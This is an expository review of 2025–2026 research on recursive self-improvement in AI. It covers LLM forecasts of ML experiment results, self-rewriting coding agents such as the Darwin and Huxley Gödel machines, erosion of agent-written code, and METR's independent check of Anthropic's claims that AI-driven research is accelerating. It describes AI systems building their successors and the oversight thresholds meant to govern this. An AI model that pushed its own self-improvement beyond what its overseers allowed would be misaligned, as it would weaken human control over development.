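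A model can choose between two ideas without predicting how much either will help. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) asked five current models to predict the exact score that a small machine-learning program would get after a change, given the program, the proposed change and the edited code. Three of the models had written the ideas, intending half of them to make the score worse, and the researchers ran each idea once. In the table, an R² of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the 269 actual outcomes perfectly, and an R² of 0 would mean that they were unrelated.

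| Model | R² | Right about whether the score would rise or fall | Its own ideas for improvement that worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 82% | not tested |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 76% | 62% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 72% | not tested |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 69% | 52% |

All five models underestimated the size of large changes. For a real gain of 2 units, Opus 5.5 typically predicted 1.2. In one case, GPT-6 Astra proposed a tenfold increase in a setting that limits how closely a dog-breed classifier fits its data, intending to lower the score. Opus 5.5 also predicted a clear fall, but the score rose. The same model's accuracy could vary widely between tasks. Opus 5.5's predictions had an R² of 0.94 on classifying toxic comments and 0.39 on classifying dog breeds.

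Even imperfect forecasts are useful when a designer has more ideas than it can test. Bansal and colleagues calculate that, under simple assumptions, the idea Opus 5.5 ranks highest would on average achieve about 70% of the gain of the best idea available. In *AI Research Preference Models*, Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026) had a language model choose which experiments a research agent should run, and the agent's average score on a set of research tasks rose from 0.684 to 0.711. When the model could also run small pilot experiments, the score rose to 0.729, a further gain about two-thirds as large as the gain from prediction alone.

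A designer also needs to know which of its forecasts to trust, so that it can skip the experiments whose results it can forecast reliably. *SciPredict* (2026) tested predictions of the results of natural science experiments, and found that models were right 14% to 26% of the time and human experts about 20%. But the experts were right on 80% of the questions they considered predictable and 5% of those they considered unpredictable, while the models could not reliably tell the two kinds apart.

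### Learning to forecast from past experiments

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models as AI Research World Models*, tested how much records of earlier experiments help a language model predict the results of new ones. They collected 2,653 experiments, totaling about 172,000 hours on H100 chips, on pretraining small language models, further training and running models efficiently. Claude Opus 5 predicted the gain from each new change, and they compared its ranking of the changes with the actual ranking.

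With no records, Opus 5's rank correlation averaged 0.51 across five kinds of experiment (1 would be a perfect ranking and 0 no better than chance). With records of other changes to the same system, it rose to 0.77. Two simple statistical methods that used the same records averaged about 0.56 and 0.60, so the records alone gave better predictions than Opus 5's general knowledge alone, and combining the two worked best.

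Records from different systems also helped, but less. For each of five small language models, predictions could draw on records from the other four, which raised the average correlation from 0.63 to 0.73. The simple methods averaged only 0.36 and 0.25. For example, several of the other systems had improved with variants of Muon, a method for adjusting a network's weights during training, so one simple method predicted a gain on a system called Nanochat. But Nanochat already used Muon, and the change made it worse. General understanding helped Opus 5 avoid this mistake, and it predicted the decline almost exactly without any records.

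Wang and colleagues repeated the test on one system with 13 language models. The correlations ranged from −0.36 to 0.62 without records and from 0.64 to 0.90 with them, so the weakest model with records did better than the strongest without. Raising Opus 5's reasoning effort from the lowest to the highest setting increased its correlation only from 0.61 to 0.65. In these tests, relevant experience improved forecasts more than more reasoning or a better model did.

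Training on past results helps too, as it did for GPT-4.1. *MLE-World* (2026) describes a model trained to predict what a machine-learning program will output, including how it will crash if it does. It predicted the results of 77.9% of new programs correctly, compared with 41.1% for the best model without such training. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), small models with this kind of training matched or outperformed much larger general models at ranking research ideas.

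These results suggest that a self-improving AI's foresight can grow with its records of past experiments, not just with its intelligence. But those records are useful only while new systems resemble old ones. The evidence that records carry over comes from language models of 100 to 190 million parameters that all work in much the same way. None of these studies tested whether the records would still help after a switch to a fundamentally different design.

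### Whether forecasts improve from one generation to the next

Two of the studies compared models of different sizes or ages and got different results. Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 the same training as GPT-4.1, and its accuracy rose only from 45.0% to 53.7%. They suspect that GPT-4.1 did better because it reasons better and knows more recent research. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Alibaba's Qwen models at different sizes. Their accuracy in choosing the better of two programs rose with size up to about 30 billion parameters, then stayed flat up to about a trillion.

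In the main test, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode, picked the better program in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs. Always choosing the more complex program was right 50.8% of the time. Running both programs and comparing their scores on practice data identified the better one on the final test 72.2% of the time, so the model's accuracy was about halfway between chance and that of running the programs. The accuracy of models that reason before answering suggests that the plateau in the Qwen family is a limit on what size alone can achieve, not evidence that forecasting has stopped improving.

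The clearest series over time comes from Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, a test of how well models design AI experiments. They asked models released since GPT-4 Turbo, whose tested version dates from April 2024, to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments on four tasks. Each model saw a description of the experiment and the results of earlier ones in the same series. Jaffe and Sherburn measured errors relative to how much scores typically changed between experiments:

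- Predicting that the score would stay the same gave an error of 0.608.
- Predicting the best score so far gave an error of 0.561.
- A perfect forecaster would have an error of at least 0.211, because repeating an experiment does not give exactly the same score. They estimated this by running 24 experiments nine times each.

Errors have fallen by about 0.05 a year, and the best models have closed half the gap between 0.608 and 0.211. If the trend continues, models will have closed 90% of the gap by October 2030, with a range from late 2029 to late 2031. However, the fitted curve assumes that errors will eventually fall to 0.211, so it cannot be used to detect a plateau above that level. The test also had no human forecasters, so its results cannot be used to compare models with experts.

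The same models improved much faster at running research. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how much computing time each model needed to match the best of at least two human experts on each of eight tasks. The model only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI wrote the code. The experts needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Opus 5.5 (range 1.15 to 4.37). Among leading models, this ratio has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. The final score relative to the experts, regardless of computing time, has doubled only every 14.6 months, with no acceleration.

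The ratio and the forecasting error are in different units, so their growth rates are not directly comparable. A model can also become a more efficient experimenter without much better foresight, for example by learning more from each result or by continuing to find improvements late in a project. The tasks in *TasteVal* give quick and reliable feedback. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method from two models on four tasks, the ratio fell by about half, although with so few tasks this could be chance.

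The forecasting series measures how foresight improves but not how complexity grows. Every model forecast the same experiments, each of which ran on a single chip, so the difficulty stayed fixed. If the extrapolation is right, the avoidable part of the forecasting error will halve about every 21 months until 2030. In the extension of Fisher's model, a designer keeps up with growing complexity only if it halves the share of side effects it misses each time the number of side effects doubles. Forecasting error is not the same as that share, but if the two fell at the same rate, the forecasters would fall behind whenever the number of side effects doubled in less than 21 months. No experiment here measures the number of side effects for successive AI systems.

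A fair test would have each generation of an AI predict the effects of changes to systems as advanced as itself. These studies changed small networks, programs that ran for no more than 15 minutes (Bansal and colleagues), or models much less capable than the forecaster. None asked a model to predict how a change to its own training would affect its successor.

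## Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves by trial and test

An AI that forecasts poorly can still improve itself if it can try many changes and keep the ones that work. How much it can improve this way depends on the resources each test uses and on how many tests it needs for one success. Since 2025, several groups have built programs that rewrite parts of themselves in this way.

### Understanding the recipe instead of the network

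One argument that foresight matters little starts from how engineers make AI models. They write a training recipe, which specifies a network's size and layout, its data and the procedure for adjusting its weights, but they do not design the connections themselves. The recipe may be only a few thousand lines of code, yet training can turn it into a model such as Llama 70B, with about 70 billion weights, without anyone having to understand the result.

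On this view, the complexity that matters to a designer is that of the recipe. Doubling the number of layers changes one number in the recipe but adds billions of weights to the trained network. If recipes stay short while networks grow, a designer of fixed ability could keep up for a long time.

A designer need not understand every weight, but the effects of a short training recipe can be as hard to predict as those of a short genome. A change to the mixture of training data may alter how a model writes code, holds a conversation and responds to dangerous requests, all at once. The number of effects grows with the model's abilities, even if the recipe stays the same length. An engineer who cannot calculate these effects has to train a model and measure them.

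Testing changes at full scale is slow and expensive. Suppose a training run takes three months on all of a company's chips, so the company can test four changes a year. If one change in 3 helps, as with 100 traits in Fisher's model, it finds an improvement every nine months on average. If one in 44 helps, it needs 11 years. Engineers therefore try changes on small models first. If each small test uses 1% of the computation of a full run, they can try 100 changes with the computation of one full run. But a small test can miss what happens at full scale. In Gundlach's analysis, most of the gain in efficiency came from changes that help only at large scale.

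A designer who works on the recipe can therefore ignore the weights, but must still either foresee the recipe's effects or have enough chips to measure them. Most of the experiments below avoid this need by leaving the model unchanged. They modify its scaffold, the software around the model that contains its instructions, its tools and the steps it follows.

### One cycle of the Darwin Gödel Machine

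Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proofs that Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires with tests. Their program begins as a simple coding agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, and it keeps an archive of the versions it creates. One cycle works as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive.
2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the log of a task it failed, and proposes one general improvement.
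3. The parent makes the improvement in a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks, which show whether it still works. If it does, it attempts 50 more, and the most promising agents attempt another 140.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Otherwise the program discards it.

When choosing parents, the program favours agents with high scores and few working children. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has nine working children gets about the same weight as one that solves 20% and has none. The changes are based on o1's informed guesses about what went wrong, and the tests are meant to catch the bad guesses.

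Zhang and colleagues ran 80 cycles on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, and the share of tasks solved rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of 225 exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Most of the useful changes were sensible engineering. One let the agent replace a few lines of a file instead of overwriting all of it, and another made it attempt a task several times and use a model to choose the best result.

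The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, or $275 per new agent. Much of this paid for tests, since running one agent on 60 tasks cost about $350. Only 41 of the 80 new agents (51.3%) could still edit code. At least two of those 41 scored lower than their parents, so fewer than half of the changes raised the score.

Zhang and colleagues also ran restricted versions of the program. The scores in this table come from the smaller sets of tasks used during the search.

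| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot | New agents that could still edit code (SWE-bench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full program | 50.0% | 38.0% | 51.3% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% | 32.5% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working version | 23.0% | 14.0% | 32.5% |
| Always changes the best-scoring agent | 39.7% | 30.0% | not given |

When the original agent made every change, the score on SWE-bench still rose by 19 points, so trial and test with a fixed designer produced nearly two-thirds of the full program's gain. The other 11 points, and the larger share of new agents that still worked in the full program, are evidence that better agents also make better changes to themselves. The evidence is modest because each SWE-bench figure comes from one run, and the full program cost about twice as much as the version with a fixed designer.

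The version without an archive did worst. A bad change made its agent worse at designing changes, and that agent then had to make the next one. An archive lets the program go back to an undamaged version, which is one way to address the risk that a self-improving AI might harm its own judgement. It works only if the tests reveal the damage or the program happens to return to an earlier version.

The improved scaffold also helped models it had not been built for, though unevenly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks with the original scaffold and 59.5% with the improved one. On Polyglot, the scaffold the program had developed with o3-mini raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score only from 35.6% to 36.8%.

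The Darwin machine could not change its language model, its tests or its rules for choosing parents and keeping agents. Zhang and colleagues hope that later versions will rewrite their own training code, but left this out because training a model takes so much computation. *Hyperagents* (2026) describes an extension that lets the program edit both the agent that solves the tasks and the procedure that generates changes.

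### How to choose the next change

The Darwin machine is built on the assumption that agents that are better at programming tasks are also better at improving themselves. Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, tested this by comparing the score that guided the machine's search with the best score among each agent's descendants. The correlation was 0.29 on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 0.38 on Polyglot, so an agent's score only weakly predicted how well its best descendant would do.

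The Huxley machine rates an agent by its clade, which is the agent and all its descendants. If agent A solves 45% of its tasks but its children average 38%, and agent B solves 40% but its children average 47%, the machine will tend to build on B. This measure correlated with the best later score at 0.78 and 0.63. Those figures give more weight to agents with more test results. When every agent counts equally, the advantage on SWE-bench shrinks to 0.51 against 0.41.

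With 800 test attempts each, the Huxley machine reached 56.7% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and the Darwin machine 53.3%, a difference of two tasks, both starting from 40%. The Huxley machine had a larger advantage in computing time, using 517 processor hours to the Darwin machine's 1,231, partly because it can stop testing weak agents early. In a longer run on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the human-checked subset, it raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5 mini from 53.2% to 61.4%.

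Judging an agent by its descendants is hindsight. If a clade has s successes and f failures, the Huxley machine's estimate of its quality is on average

(1 + s) / (2 + s + f)

After 30 successes and 18 failures, a change's estimated success rate is 62%. Before any tests, the estimate is 50% for every change, so the machine cannot tell a promising untested change from a bad one.

Darzi, Balija and He (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget*, added a small amount of foresight by testing 96 changes to a coding agent's scaffold and fitting a simple formula to the results. The formula predicts an agent's score from its parent's score and eight numbers summarising the text of the change. In each of 24 rounds, they used it to pick one of eight proposed changes to test. Its predictions were poor, with a rank correlation with measured scores between 0.18 and 0.34. That is less than half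 what Claude Opus 5 reached on training experiments when it had records of similar ones.

Poor predictions were still useful. The table shows average scores over 12 runs on tasks not used in the search. The number of test attempts was the same for the last two columns.

| Model and test | Original agent | Huxley rule | Prediction formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval+ | 82.3% | 86.5% | 86.6% |
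| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Polyglot | 57.4% | 64.0% | 65.2% |
| GPT-4o, HumanEval+ | 81.2% | 85.1% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o, Polyglot | 22.0% | 25.7% | 28.4% |

The formula did at least as well as the Huxley rule in all four cases, although some of the differences may be chance. For GPT-4o on HumanEval+, a set of programming problems, the 95% interval for the formula's advantage runs from −0.9 to 4.7 points. The search using the formula used about two-thirds or more of its test attempts on the 96 initial changes and then tested only 24 new agents, compared with 144 or 176 for the Huxley rule. Darzi and colleagues kept the formula fixed throughout the search, so the experiment does not show whether its predictions get worse as the agent becomes less like the versions that supplied the data.

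### Stronger successors

The Darwin and Huxley machines base each change on one failed attempt at a task. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also lets the agent compare its attempts at different tasks, or its attempt at a task with another agent's attempt at the same one.

Suppose a task depends on ten features of the scaffold, and one of them is faulty. After a single failure, any of the ten could be the cause. If the same fault makes the agent fail a second task that shares only three of those features, the cause must be one of the three, and the chance that a random guess is right rises from 1 in 10 to 1 in 3. The agent gains foresight from records it already has, without a better model or more tests.

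Liu and colleagues support this with a proof and simulations. Both assume that each feature has one correct setting that doesn't depend on the others. This assumption leaves out the interactions that make complex designs hard to change, so the simulations cannot show whether the method would keep working as a scaffold's features become more interdependent.

The gains on real tests were large. The table lists results with different language models, so it is not a ranking of the machines.

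| Machine | Language model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| Darwin | o3-mini | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% |
| Huxley | GPT-5 mini | SWE-bench Verified | 53.2% | 61.4% |
| Mendel | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.3% |

The scaffold from the Mendel run also worked with a different model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which scored 96.9% on Polyglot using it. A better scaffold can evidently improve an unchanged model's performance a lot. At 93.3%, though, the agent fails only about 15 of the 225 exercises, which leaves little room to measure further improvement on Polyglot.

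Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, applied the same idea to an agent that does AI research. During eight days without human help, their system, AIDE², found seven successive improvements to its own code, including a new way of searching for solutions and ways of compressing its growing notes. It kept the changes that did best on hidden evaluations, and the gains carried over to kinds of work that were not part of the run. This experiment comes closest to the case that matters, because a self-improving AI would need to do AI research to build its successor. But AIDE² improved a research agent's efficiency, and seven improvements are too few to show whether later ones become harder to find.

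### When nothing outside the system checks the result

All these programs depend on tests that people wrote. In the paper where they conjectured an introspection threshold, Zhang and colleagues review what happens without such tests. In Self-Refine, a model criticises its own answer and rewrites it, and the gains stop after a few rounds. In other experiments, such revision often made the reasoning worse. Some models failed to correct a mistake even when shown where it was.

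An example shows why such gains would level off. Suppose an answer contains ten mistakes and the model can recognise four of them. The first round of revision removes those four. After that, the model finds nothing more to fix, but each further round may spoil something that was right. If each one adds a mistake that the model cannot recognise, the answer has ten mistakes again after four more rounds. A test, by contrast, can reveal mistakes that the model would never have noticed.

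Self-Refine does not create a successor, so this evidence applies to self-improving AI only through the shared principle that a judge with the designer's blind spots cannot correct for them.

Self-improving programs also tend to work on problems where results are easy to check. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves*, surveyed 45 recent self-improvement systems and found that 69% worked towards a target a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. They also counted 55 self-improvement loops in 22 fields and rated each field from one to five by how people check results there, where one means a computer runs a test and five means an expert judges work that has no single right answer. All but two of the loops were in fields rated three or lower.

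This could simply mean that AI models know more about the fields with easy checks. Tan and colleagues examined this in 17 fields. The link between easy checking and the number of loops remained strong after they adjusted for the models' knowledge (a correlation of −0.67 with the rung). The link between knowledge and the number of loops weakened to 0.45 after they adjusted for checking, and was no longer statistically significant. Models know a lot about economics, law, history, philosophy and clinical decisions, but these fields have hardly any loops. However, researchers choose convenient problems, so the count doesn't show that loops in these fields would fail.

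Tan and colleagues built MetaRSI-v1, a system that can change its own training data, scaffold and weights. They note that changing one of these changes the conditions the other two were made for. For example, a scaffold might include an instruction to check units because the model used to skip that step. After further training the model may check units without the instruction, which then only takes up space. MetaRSI-v1 therefore gathers fresh evidence about itself after each change that alters its abilities. A designer that works on all three parts has to keep updating its picture of the system, and if that takes longer as the system grows, foresight requires more work even when each change is simple.

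### What a score on a fixed test measures

The rising scores of the Darwin machine and its successors are good evidence that programs can improve themselves by trial and test, but weaker evidence that the programs' foresight grew. A score rises whenever a program tries enough changes and keeps the good ones, even if the share of good changes stays the same or slowly falls.

Selection can also make an improvement look larger than it is. Suppose 80 agents each attempt 60 tasks, with an independent 50% chance of solving each one. The best agent would score about 65% by luck alone. Retesting the agents on new tasks removes much of this exaggeration. In the experiments by Darzi and colleagues, the best of the 96 initial changes in each run raised the score on unseen tasks by only 1.6 to 3.2 points on average.

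The test also stays the same while the program changes. A scaffold with 50 extra features is tested on the same exercises as the original, and none of them measures how hard the scaffold has become to modify. The test can even reward a decline in abilities it does not measure, as with the series of updates that each raised the timed score and lowered the true score.

Experiments would give better evidence if they recorded, for each generation, the program's size, how many of its parts a typical change affects, and the share of proposed changes that work. The closest available figures come from the Darwin machine, where 51.3% of new agents still worked when the agents improved themselves, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every change. These are averages over a whole run, so they don't show whether the share was rising or falling at the end.

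### Agents that keep extending their own code

Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026) measured what happens as a design grows in *SlopCodeBench*. They gave coding agents 36 programming problems, each with three to eight stages, for a total of 196 stages. At each stage the agent has to extend its own earlier code, with no memory of writing it and without seeing the tests. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. Later stages add other programming languages, searches by code structure and automatic corrections, so an agent that wrote the first version for Python alone may have to rewrite much of it.

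None of the 15 models solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT-5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of the stages. Across the models, the share of solutions that passed all the tests of a stage's main features fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, while the average cost of a stage more than doubled.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured the "erosion" of the code, which is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. They calculate a function's complexity by multiplying the number of independent paths through it by the square root of its number of lines, and they count a function as complicated if it has more than 10 paths. For example, a program might have one function with 16 paths and 100 lines, and ten functions with 4 paths and 16 lines each. The large function has a complexity of 160, and the ten small ones also add up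 to 160, so the program's erosion is 50%. High erosion means that much of the program runs through a few complicated functions, where a change is likely to have side effects.

The agents' code became more eroded in 77% of their attempts. It was about twice as eroded as the code in 473 open-source projects written largely by people, and it deteriorated about five times as fast. Agents told to write clean code started with better code, but it deteriorated at the same rate and passed slightly fewer tests.

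As the code grew, complete success became rarer and more expensive, but the share of detailed tests that the agents passed fell only from 62.7% to 57.7%. Later stages may be harder, so the state of the code may not be the only cause of the fall in success. The standard is also strict, because an early mistake counts against every later stage until the agent repairs it. Agents that could see the tests, as people usually can, would probably catch more of their own errors.

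The results for successive models from two companies bear on whether designers get better at keeping their designs manageable.

| Model | Stages at which it passed every test | Average erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 0.51 |
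| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 0.49 |

OpenAI's later models wrote much less eroded code and passed more stages. Anthropic's later models did neither, although the differences between them are small compared with the variation from problem to problem. So the ability to build something that stays easy to change can improve from one model to the next, but doesn't always. Both companies have since released stronger models, and the OpenAI results are a reason to expect some of them to do better on this test.

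## What AI laboratories' own research shows

At the leading AI companies, models already do much of the work on the models that will replace them. This is a harder test of foresight than coding exercises, because the models are changing some of the largest systems that exist, and those systems keep growing. Most of the figures come from the companies themselves, especially Anthropic, which has published the most. Between August and October 2026, researchers from METR checked some of these figures against Anthropic's internal data.

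### How much of the work AI does

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase as of May. Before Anthropic launched its coding agent in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits. The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

Neither figure converts easily into a measure of research progress. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* argues that nobody knows how to convert the share of code AI writes into an estimate of how much it speeds up engineers. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity and ignores quality.

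In a note for METR (2026), Thomas Kwa tried to calculate how much eight times as much code would increase research output. In one standard economic model, if coding used to take a fraction β of a researcher's time and code output grows M-fold, the researcher's total output grows by a factor of M^β. If β is one half and M is 8, that factor is 2.83. All his models gave a factor above 2, assuming that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

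Researchers give higher numbers when asked directly. In a March 2026 poll of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much as they would without AI. By October, staff who used the most capable internal model put the factor at about 12 on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR considers these answers very weak evidence because staff gave them with little effort and one person's speed-up is not the same as the whole company's, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and framing.

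Controlled experiments would be better, but they have become hard to run. METR had been timing software developers to see how much AI speeds them up. It reported that by February 2026, so many refused to work without AI that the results were no longer reliable.

Anthropic also publishes an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads" under human supervision. This share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, as rated by Anthropic's own models. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Rodriguez describes the research Claude leads as research it does from end to end. The index is the most direct measure of how far AI has taken over the designer's job, but it doesn't measure how often Claude's ideas turned out to be right or how many it had to try.

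### How fast progress has become

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for AI-driven progress. Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that meeting it requires Anthropic to observe or expect progress at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much, with the automation of research as a plausible cause.

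In August 2026, Anthropic said publicly that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. In the system card it released with Claude Opus 5.5 in September, it still reported no sustained doubling. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, recalls that Anthropic put the speed-up at a factor of 1.5 or more in that card, and at about 1.7 in the card for a later model, Haiku 5.5.

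METR's researchers examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its staff from mid-August to late October. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) relies partly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on that index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR estimates that progress on well-defined tasks has roughly doubled in speed, though the factor could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. METR's figure is higher than those in the system cards partly because it includes models that Anthropic has not released. Mowshowitz notes that the data for the public models alone could be read as a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared.

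The September finding now looks out of date. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a filing for its planned stock-market listing, which Cotra quotes, Anthropic said that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic said in its latest filing that it has met the threshold.

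Headlines overstate how certain the doubling is. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. Rodriguez reports that Toby Ord also arrived at about 1.4, by a different method. Ord pointed out that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, answered that METR's main evidence was always something other than the scores, which were only the part Anthropic allowed it to publish.

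Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepts that this makes METR's work harder to check. METR takes no payment from AI companies, although they give it access to their models. Anthropic has conflicting incentives, because fast progress appeals to investors but crossing the threshold brings expensive safety commitments. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration.

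The cause of the acceleration is harder to establish than its speed. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and thinks other factors played a larger part in late 2025. The material Anthropic removed includes the reasoning behind the 80% estimate.

Ramez Naam, whose 2014 model predicted that self-improvement would level off, read the evidence differently two months earlier. In *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (September 2026), he estimated that the loop in which AI improves AI would need to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* summarises his reasons. Naam thought OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short chunks of research, that each gain in capability would bring a smaller speed-up than the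 last, and that overall progress had not yet accelerated.

METR's findings count against Naam's last point, at least for Anthropic. They don't refute the estimate of the loop's strength, because AI can double a company's speed and still fall short of the self-sustaining acceleration that Cunningham and colleagues define. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas offer some support for Naam. They found that each unit of AI progress has required more research spending than the one before, and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

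### More trials or better foresight

Even a reliable doubling wouldn't show that foresight had improved. Suppose a company tests 100 changes a month and finds that 10 help. A year later, it finds 20 useful changes a month. The table uses invented numbers to show three ways this could happen.

| | Changes tested per month | Share that help | Useful changes per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 10% | 10 |
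| Later, with better foresight | 100 | 20% | 20 |
| Later, with more tests | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| Later, with many more tests and worse foresight | 400 | 5% | 20 |

In the last row, the AI's foresight grows more slowly than its complexity, yet progress has doubled. A capabilities index would rise equally fast in all three cases. Telling them apart requires knowing how many changes were tested and what share helped, and the published figures include neither.

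Anthropic's staff describe something that sounds a lot like more testing. One researcher, quoted by Rodriguez, credited some promising discoveries to the fact that "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

Speed can substitute for foresight, as an incident at Anthropic shows. After a routine upgrade, tens of thousands of training jobs began to crash, a side effect nobody had foreseen. Claude tried one setting after another until it found the obscure debugging option responsible, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, where a person would have needed two or three days, and the quick diagnosis kept the damage small.

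Anthropic's speed-up task is a cleaner measurement. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. The model rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

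Anthropic warns that these figures depend on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves. Successive speed-ups also multiply, which exaggerates the gap between the models. If every successful change made the code 10% faster, a threefold speed-up would take about 12 changes and a 52-fold speed-up about 42. On that assumption, Mythos Preview would have found about three and a half times as many useful changes as Opus 4, rather than 17 times as many. It could have done so by making better guesses or more of them, but Anthropic doesn't report how many versions each model tried.

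Foresight may be an unstated part of Cotra's arithmetic. Capability depends on training computation and on how efficiently the software uses it. For capability to grow twice as fast while training computation grows at its old rate, software efficiency must grow two to three times as fast as before. Efficiency gains come from researchers' labour and from experiments on chips. Cotra assumes both matter equally, so the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour. Researchers' labour must then be four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten, because a faster pace uses up the easy improvements sooner and the remaining ones take more work.

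If she is right, and the supply of chips for experiments has grown no faster than before, each hour of experimental computing now yields two to three times as much improvement. Better choice of experiments, smaller experiments, or fewer runs wasted on faulty code could each have that effect. But the supply of chips may well have grown faster, since METR's finding concerns the computation for training and doesn't settle how much went to experiments or to running AI agents. The recent surge in OpenAI's use of computing power for internal coding suggests how much computing power agents can use.

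The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, quoted in Noahpinion, expects self-improvement to take off soon because AI research resembles the kind of mathematics that models are unusually good at, where persistence uncovers many easy results. This argument depends little on foresight. It would explain rapid progress now, but progress would slow when the easy results ran out, unless the models had learned to predict where the harder ones are.

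### Choosing the next step

One of Anthropic's measurements isolates judgement. The company looked through sessions from early 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher chose a direction that turned out to be a detour. Various Claude models saw only the work up to each moment and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

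Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. The models could not run anything before they answered, so more trials or faster work cannot explain the gain. Most forecasting experiments use small networks, but these problems concerned systems much closer to the models' own successors.

The result is still modest. The 13-point gain amounts to about 17 of the 129 moments, which Anthropic chose because the researcher had done badly. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If the 20% holds for Mythos Preview too, and a project contained equal numbers of both kinds of moment, the judge would prefer the model's proposal in about 42% of them. The team would have to know beforehand which kind of moment it was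 facing to benefit. Every model faced the same past moments, so the test measures how judgement improves on problems of fixed difficulty, as the forecasting series in *TasteVal* does.

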